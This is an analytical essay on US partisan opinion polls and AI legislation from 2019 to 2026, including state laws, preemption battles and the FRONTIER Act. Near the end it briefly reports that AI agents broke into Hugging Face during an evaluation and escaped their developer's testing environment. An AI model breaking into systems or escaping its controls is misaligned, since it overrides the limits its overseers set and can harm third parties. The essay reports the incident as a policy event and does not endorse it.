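"Everyday life" covers everything from homework help to lost jobs, so Pew's question reveals little about catastrophic risk. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, have the same problem. With money from their university and research foundations, these University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. One of the two highest ratings was the choice of 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans.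 But the researchers had just described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend movies. A person worried about bad driving and a person worried about extinction could have picked the same answer. (Their summary puts Republicans well ahead on AI's expected benefits, at 84 percent. That looks like a copying error, since the detailed table has about 76 percent of each party expecting AI to be at least somewhat beneficial.)

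The questions in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) deal much more directly with catastrophe. The institute, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. It asked them to agree or disagree that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch," and 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed. Nearly as many in both parties agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Support was just as broad for stopping companies from building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

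The sample had only about 339 Republicans, so a five-point gap could be due to chance. The question format is a bigger worry, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. The institute also didn't specify how an off switch would work. The result is good evidence that human control of AI is a valence issue, but weak evidence of support for any particular law.

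Other questions in the survey made people choose between alternatives. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory safety standards over no regulation. The no-regulation option left users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI, which was probably easy to reject. On the fairer question of whether government review of new models should be required or voluntary, 65 percent chose required and 22 percent chose voluntary.

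The gap between the parties stayed fairly small across these wordings, but which party was more supportive varied. Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards, by 67 to 61 percent. Republicans were more likely to support national-security testing, by 65 to 56 percent, and controls on exporting AI to adversaries, by 72 to 61 percent. The institute calls the partisan differences "negligible," which is fair for the off switch but understates the 11-point gap on export controls.

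Pollsters who aren't promoting a campaign have found similar results. In May 2026, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans thought AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC. In that survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

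On some of these questions, people differ more by age than by party, but the direction of the age gap varies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. In the Wisconsin survey, the youngest adults were the most likely to call AI very risky and the oldest were the least likely.

### Wider gaps on pace, government and companies

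AP-NORC also asked about the speed of AI development, and 76 percent of Democrats but only 54 percent of Republicans thought it was too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar gap when it surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Annenberg calls this bipartisan because it is a majority of each party, but the parties differ by 24 points and the Republican majority is narrow.

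Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of technology companies have diverged quickly. Axios and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies. In 2024 OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points. (These are points on a reputation scale, not percentages of respondents.) The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. The gap for Anthropic was one point. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A single exception is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that partisans judge these firms partly by their relations with the president.

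Republicans and Democrats also seem to be diverging in how they feel about AI in general. In the Harris survey, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

Taken together, Pew's results and those last figures show Republicans more worried in 2023, the two parties level in 2025, and Democrats more worried by mid-2026. The agreement in 2025 may have been the moment when two trends crossed. The comparison is rough, because the institute asked about concern over "the risks" while Pew asked about everyday life, and the two drew their samples differently. Still, the White House changed hands between 2023 and 2025, and one would expect such a shift if voters take cues from their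 party's leaders.

Democrats are also more worried about their jobs. Annenberg found that 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

Republicans and Democrats disagree about working with other countries on AI about as much as they disagree about the pace of development. The Fox News pollsters asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. The AI Policy Institute found a much smaller gap, with 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans in favor of coordinating with allies on standards. The institute's pollsters used "allies," a friendlier term than "other countries," and did not make respondents choose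 between coordination and independence.

### How both can be true

*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of poll results that names no sponsor, is useful because it reports the same voters' views on both the danger and the president. The pollster surveyed 1,007 likely voters in online panels in mid-September 2026, so the figures need the same caution as the AI Policy Institute's. Safety was a higher priority than innovation for 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans, but only 4 percent of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40 percent of Republicans.

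In an even more partisan question, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. The table lists that question and nine others in order of the gap between the parties.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in everyday life | Pew, 2025, reported by Tech Brew | 51% | 50% | 1 |
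| AI very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| Coordinate with other countries | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
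| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Harris would have done better than Trump on AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

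The partisan gap is smallest on questions about the danger and largest on questions about the people in charge of dealing with it. A Republican and a Democrat can both fear that AI will escape human control and still disagree about whether Trump is doing a good job, as they do on nearly every other issue. Answers about whether the government has done "too little" also partly reflect opinions of Trump, because he was president in early 2026.

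Pew found in 2025 that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 33 percent trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36 percent trusted the United States and 54 percent trusted the EU. Democrats usually have more faith in regulation than Republicans, so their low trust in American regulators probably has a lot to do with who was president. If so, the pattern could change with the next president, even if voters in both parties stayed as worried about AI as they are now.

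Legislating an AI off switch is difficult because a bill has to specify who will enforce it. Poll questions don't specify who controls the switch, but Congress would have to give that power to an agency, a court or the companies themselves, and the parties trust different ones.

Opinion on AI policy is still unsettled, though. In the September sheet, 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Annenberg's 65-point gap on Harris and Trump was the smallest of the eight issues it tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Few voters in either party support preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. When the AI Policy Institute asked about it, 16 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans would have barred states from regulating AI.

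Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet, and the polls conflict. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from late September, 42 percent of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29 percent chose Republicans. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published a week earlier, also found a significant Democratic advantage. But in a New York Times/Siena poll that month, Republicans led on AI by 42 to 40 percent, within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that AI was the only issue in that poll on which they led.

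When pollsters let people reject both parties, many do. AP-NORC found that 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Pew had found in July that 51 percent agreed with neither party's approach to AI policy, according to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed*. Some of the respondents who picked a party in the Quinnipiac and Siena polls were probably expressing general loyalty to that party.

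### Worried voters with other priorities

Politicians can ignore a worry that doesn't affect votes. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

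The poll doesn't establish that voters are indifferent to AI risk, because respondents could list only two issues, and someone frightened of AI can still think a member of Congress has more power over grocery prices. Some respondents may also have used the extinction question to express dislike of AI. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, saying that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

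Other polls from that spring also found that AI had low salience. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in battleground congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress. Navigator, a progressive polling project, had not offered AI as an answer in its four earlier rounds. Congressional staff had a similar impression. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), pollsters asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Seven percent of the Democrats and 5 percent of the Republicans listed AI or data centers.

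AI was more prominent by the autumn. Rothschild wrote in mid-September that fears about AI had "burst into the open" after warnings of its potentially disastrous capabilities. Quinnipiac included AI among seven "top issues" that month and found that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on it. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 35 percent named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

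That figure isn't comparable with the 6 percent from June because The Argument limited people to two issues. AP-NORC's respondents could evidently name many more, since 85 percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living and 64 percent the war with Iran. If AP-NORC had allowed only two answers, AI's share would have been far smaller.

Two other autumn surveys give no sign that AI had become a top issue for voters. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, surveyed 5,062 adults for Pew around the start of October. Among registered voters, 84 percent considered the economy very important to their vote, and AI was not among the five other issues that the report listed as important to majorities. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup at the end of October that voters' top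 priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. AI probably did become more important to voters between June and November, from a very low level, but none of these pollsters asked the same question in both months.

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, were the part of AI that did affect some votes. Kiley and colleagues found that 75 percent of Democratic voters and 44 percent of Republican voters disliked officials who supported building data centers in their area. Only 14 percent of Republicans liked such officials. In a Gallup survey cited by EconoTimes, 30 percent of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. After the November 3 election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters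 opposed having one built in their community. In Ohio, where data centers were a campaign issue, CBS News exit polls (2026) showed that the people who opposed them voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat.

Voters may oppose data centers for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Higher energy costs are a common complaint, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern over the past year about AI's environmental impact. The AI Policy Institute's June survey offers a rough way to separate these motives. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57 percent of voters preferred a ban. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to meet safety and security rules, support for the same ban fell by about a third, to 38 percent. That second option also included job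 protections such as worker retraining, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the safety rules.

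## How AI lawmaking began with agreement and lost it

State legislators' early views on AI were much like voters' views now. Members of both parties worried about it and disagreed about how much the government should do. Between 2019 and 2022, a few states passed the country's first laws regulating AI, mostly with votes from both parties. By June 2026, Congress was arguing over whether states should be free to pass such laws, and both parties were divided.

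### What state legislators thought in 2021

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to all 7,355 U.S. state legislators. Offices in 44 states sent 129 responses, a response rate of about 2 percent.

Almost all the respondents wanted AI "carefully managed," and 65 percent thought it was better to start regulating it now than to wait. Given two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one playing them down.

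Democrats and Republicans disagreed about who should manage AI. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats supported formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI, and they thought lawmakers should listen more to private companies. The parties also disagreed about some uses of AI. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. For self-driving cars, an issue not identified with either party, they were 28 and 31 percent.

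The survey's sample is small, so its evidence of disagreement is stronger than its evidence of agreement. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap between the parties has to reach roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gaps on policing, weapons and formal regulation are well above that. The six-point gap on social and ethical risks could reflect identical views in the two parties or a real difference of 20 points. The people who answered were probably more interested in AI than the 98 percent who didn't. They resembled state legislators overall in sex, chamber and length of service, but 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. Autonomous weapons were the closest the questions came to catastrophic risk.

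### An Idaho bill changes its subject

The researchers also studied five state laws through votes, hearings and floor debates. They looked for four partisan triggers, features of a bill that can set the parties against each other: how supporters define the problem, the policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and the policy subsystem that handles the bill. AI touches so many subjects that a bill's supporters can often choose among subsystems. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when supporters attach a bill to the one with the friendliest politics. Unlike taking a bill to a friendlier committee, this changes the subject that legislators think they are voting on.

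Idaho's House Bill 118, from 2019, dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and its supporters told a House committee that algorithms could introduce racial bias. Representative Hartgen replied that the systems didn't consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defense lawyers, said that cash bail was already unfair because it favored people with money, and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" that would delay bail reform.

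The sponsor, Republican representative Chaney, then changed his argument. He said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. His ally Jeff Clayton, of the American Bail Coalition, told the committee that transparency was the heart of the bill, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. They were now discussing whether state agencies should rely on software that citizens can't inspect, a question with no settled party line. The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney agreed to an amendment that dropped the bias requirement and kept public access to documents about the software, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed the amended bill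 unanimously.

Clayton's members had a commercial interest in the bill because they insure bail and lose business when courts release defendants without it. Republicans who normally listen to business therefore had an established industry asking them to regulate a newer one. The bill gave the people who had wanted protection against racial bias the right to read documents instead.

The other four laws went through similar debates with different results.

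| Law | Problem in the debate | Requirement | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Racial bias, then secrecy | Public access to documents about pretrial software | Bail insurers in favor, defense lawyers against | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and transparency | Employers tell applicants that AI will review their interview videos, and get consent | No serious outside opposition; Chamber of Commerce in favor | Both parties in favor |
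| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Employers report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some legislators objected to the burden on small business | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Racial discrimination in insurance | Insurers test their own systems and report | 10 insurance associations against, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups in favor | Party line |
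| Colorado, 2022 | Several harms of facial recognition, including racial bias | Police and schools pause new purchases while a working group studies the subject | Six academics in favor, two industry witnesses against | Republicans divided |

The two Colorado laws make the best comparison because legislators in the same state voted on them a year apart. The 2022 law was stricter but got more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance law, so the choice of policy tool can't explain the difference. The academic witnesses, the link to schools, or the absence of a large industry defending its existing business might explain it. Because these factors all changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

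Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus," in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step toward stronger ones and Republicans accepted them partly because they might prevent stronger ones. If so, the parties had never agreed on how much to regulate, and their disagreement became visible when a bill contained stronger rules. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they couldn't see what happens when a trigger prevents a bill from passing.

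Two larger counts also suggest that the early agreement was limited. In *Making AI policy*, a podcast interview by Grossmann (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Democrats were more interested in the bills that protected consumers, while neither party stood out on the rest, which were mostly about economic development. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills introduced between 2023 and 2025. Every state had at least one, but the most active were Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and high-income states with Democratic governors. Counts of introduced bills show who was keen to legislate, but not who would have voted for the bills.

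### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first major federal AI policy the parties disagreed about. Besides its provision on DNA screening, it required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy or public health to share safety test results with the government before release, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). The opening paragraph of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists fraud, discrimination, the displacement of workers, weakened competition and threats to national security among the dangers of irresponsible use.

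The state cases suggest that combining the testing of dangerous models with civil rights and labor policy in one order was risky. Republicans who might have supported the testing also had to accept policies on which the parties already disagreed. The 2024 Republican platform said the order "imposes radical leftwing ideas on the development of this technology."

Trump may have revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office less because of its content than because Biden had issued it. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) reports that the order was one of nearly 80 Biden-era actions that Trump revoked that day. He would probably have revoked a narrower order on AI testing too, though perhaps with less support from his party.

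### A law against fake nude images

Congress easily passed one AI measure in 2025, the Take It Down Act. In October 2023, classmates of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Neither the girls' schools nor the social media companies did much about it. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) describes how Berry's mother contacted Senator Cruz's office, which drafted the act. Klobuchar became its Democratic co-leader. Talks between the same two senators on an AI safety bill stalled in 2026.

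The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2. CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act"* reported that both no votes came from Republicans. President Trump signed the act in May 2025.

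Cruz's staff had worked to keep technology companies from opposing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Meta and Snapchat endorsed it. The bill relied on the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement and did not change Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists more than 120 supporting organizations and reports that nearly every state already had a law on the subject. Congress was filling gaps in those laws, so no one had to choose between federal and state power.

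Most Democrats voted for the bill despite objections to it. A dozen organizations warned the Senate that people could abuse the removal rule to suppress lawful speech, and House Democrats worried that Trump had weakened the commission too much for it to enforce the law. Melania Trump's support didn't drive Democrats away either, and a Cruz spokesperson said her support got the bill to the House floor quickly. This is slight evidence against the theory that a president's involvement always divides the parties, though the theory may apply less to a first lady or to a bill that would embarrass anyone who voted against it.

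Berry and Mani could tell members of Congress what had happened to them. People who want laws against catastrophic AI risk have to ask Congress to act on a forecast that their opponents can dispute.

### The 99–1 vote

A few weeks after the House passed the Take It Down Act, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on states enforcing most laws regulating AI to Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. PolitiFact reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on June 3 that she would have voted no if she had known about the AI section.

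Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Republicans usually agree about competing with China, but this argument didn't unite them. Some had valuable AI laws in their own states, and some feared losing federal money for broadband, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) also reports worries about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

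Cruz, who was managing the provision in the Senate, kept softening it. By the end, it would only have barred states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). He also reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked for years on children's online safety. It included a five-year limit and exceptions for laws on subjects such as child protection and deepfakes (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*).

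Under the compromise, even exempted state laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and 130 organizations warned in a letter that this wording could still doom laws protecting children. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reports that Blackburn turned against the deal when Cruz wouldn't remove the phrase. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the provision, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1.

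The 99–1 count greatly overstates how much the senators agreed. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported a few days before the vote that most of the 47 Democrats were ready to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Cruz urged his colleagues to remove it once he knew he had lost. Many of the 99 therefore voted after the outcome was clear, and some had earlier supported the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The senators also hadn't taken a position on catastrophic risk. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Blackburn about technology companies exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives."

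### Republicans against Republicans

The White House tried again that autumn, when Trump pressed Republicans to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. His AI adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supported the effort. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the proposal "an insult to voters," and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked it on his podcast, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. Republican leaders left the ban out of the bill.

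On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. He couldn't cancel state laws on his own authority, so he relied on lawsuits and federal funding. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program. Trump's advisers were to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but not those on child safety, Blackburn's main concern.

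The order also revived the argument over race. Its example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which Trump said might force AI models to give false answers. In Idaho, Chaney had needed to shift the discussion away from racial bias to win over opponents of his bill. By raising the subject, Trump made it easier to describe state regulation as a Democratic project, even though some of the bills came from Republicans.

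In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Republican-controlled Utah that it opposed an "unfixable" AI transparency bill, according to a letter described in the Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI*. The bill died, and a child-safety advocate blamed the White House memo. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Florida Senate passed an AI bill DeSantis supported, but the Republican House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found the same thing in other Republican-led states. Democrats played little part in these defeats, as one would expect when a president opposes action.

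### Democrats against Democrats

Democrats mostly opposed the attempts to preempt state laws, but they disagreed about how strict those laws should be. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophic harm, but the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, and that December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act. Both laws make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They deal much more directly with catastrophe than the laws of 2019 to 2022, and both came from states that Democrats control.

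The political scientist Kyle Saunders maps the factions in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. The Democratic skeptics include Senator Elizabeth Warren, Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, and Senator Bernie Sanders. Warren and Khan object mainly to large companies' power, and Sanders to job losses. Newsom, the investor Reid Hoffman and the Chamber of Progress, a corporate-funded group that blames Biden's technology policy for losing voters, are friendlier to AI. The Republican skeptics include Blackburn, Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, while Sacks, Vice President Vance and Andreessen favor faster development. Saunders thinks skeptics in the two parties sound alike but would govern differently. Khan, for example, used antitrust cases, while Hawley wants to change Section 230.

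The map is Saunders's own judgment and covers politicians and donors, not voters. It is also a poor guide to views on catastrophic risk. It places Newsom, who signed SB 53, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, on the side friendly to AI. A politician can be enthusiastic about AI and still want rules for its most dangerous forms, so dividing people into supporters and opponents misses much of the disagreement over safety.

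*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the AI industry, made Bores its main target when he ran for Congress and planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against him. Elon Musk had already put about $300 million behind Trump in 2024, though not only because of AI. The effect of such money is hard to judge, since a planned advertising campaign doesn't show that voters will respond to it, but other legislators considering a bill like Bores's would have noticed. By contrast, two of the largest DNA suppliers had endorsed the bill that would regulate them.

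Labor, jobs and investment divide Democrats too. Parinandi told Grossmann that many Democrats had become hesitant to regulate AI because they wanted the industry's money. He cited Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who was trying to make his state a hub for data centers.

### Two federal proposals in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that revived part of the Biden order he had revoked. It asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough, based on their hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Participation is voluntary, and in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial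 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) Trump ruled out using the section on early access to create a licensing requirement. The order does not cover civil rights or labor. A Republican president had accepted early government access to dangerous models once it was voluntary and a matter of cybersecurity.

Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, with two more members of each party. It would set federal rules for developers of the most advanced models and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The draft was an attempted trade in which Republicans would get preemption and Democrats would get binding safety rules. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the hacking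 ability of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had persuaded her.

The House Democrats' own commission on AI criticized Obernolte and Trahan's draft, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported, and groups that wanted states to stay free to regulate objected to its preemption clause. Industry and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies and was working on its own preemption proposal. It wanted support from Blackburn, who had helped defeat the previous one (Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026)). At the end of June, Obernolte and Trahan had not yet introduced their draft as a bill.

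## Congress after the AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' abilities. People who wanted a law against catastrophic AI risk could now cite an incident as well as a forecast. If focusing events open policy windows, the effect should be visible in the months after July. By early December, members of Congress had made many more proposals, but none had become law.

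The break-in met only part of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, but unlike an oil spill, it left no injured community to demand a remedy. It mattered mostly for what it revealed about AI systems that act on their own, and people can disagree about what it revealed.

### A bill that was ready in July

Obernolte and Trahan had already been revising their draft since June, after the House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On July 23 they introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

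In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." But she and the other five sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, had already supported the June draft. The incident strengthened their argument but had not yet brought them a new cosponsor.

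The bill covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a company's duties grow with its size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks at release and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to let a government-licensed organization judge whether the plan was good enough. This last duty is the most demanding, because a company could pass the yearly audit with an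 inadequate plan.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than mass death or the collapse of self-government. It covers a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Unsupervised hacking by a model would therefore qualify if the possible damage were large enough.

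The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90, renewable only on new findings. Willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes this the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a model on those grounds, so companies would know the limits of the new power.

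The sponsors had also rewritten the preemption clause. The July version covers fewer subjects than the June draft's three-year ban, but it has no expiry date. It would preempt state laws on outside audits, incident reports and developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and decide what their own agencies buy.

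Some critics of the June draft responded more favorably to the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases, which collects political statements. AVERI has an obvious interest in a bill that mandates audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also considered the bill an improvement but still objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

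By Kingdon's standard, the policy stream was ready. A detailed remedy with sponsors from both parties existed before most of Congress was looking for one. But the bill has not advanced since it was referred to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

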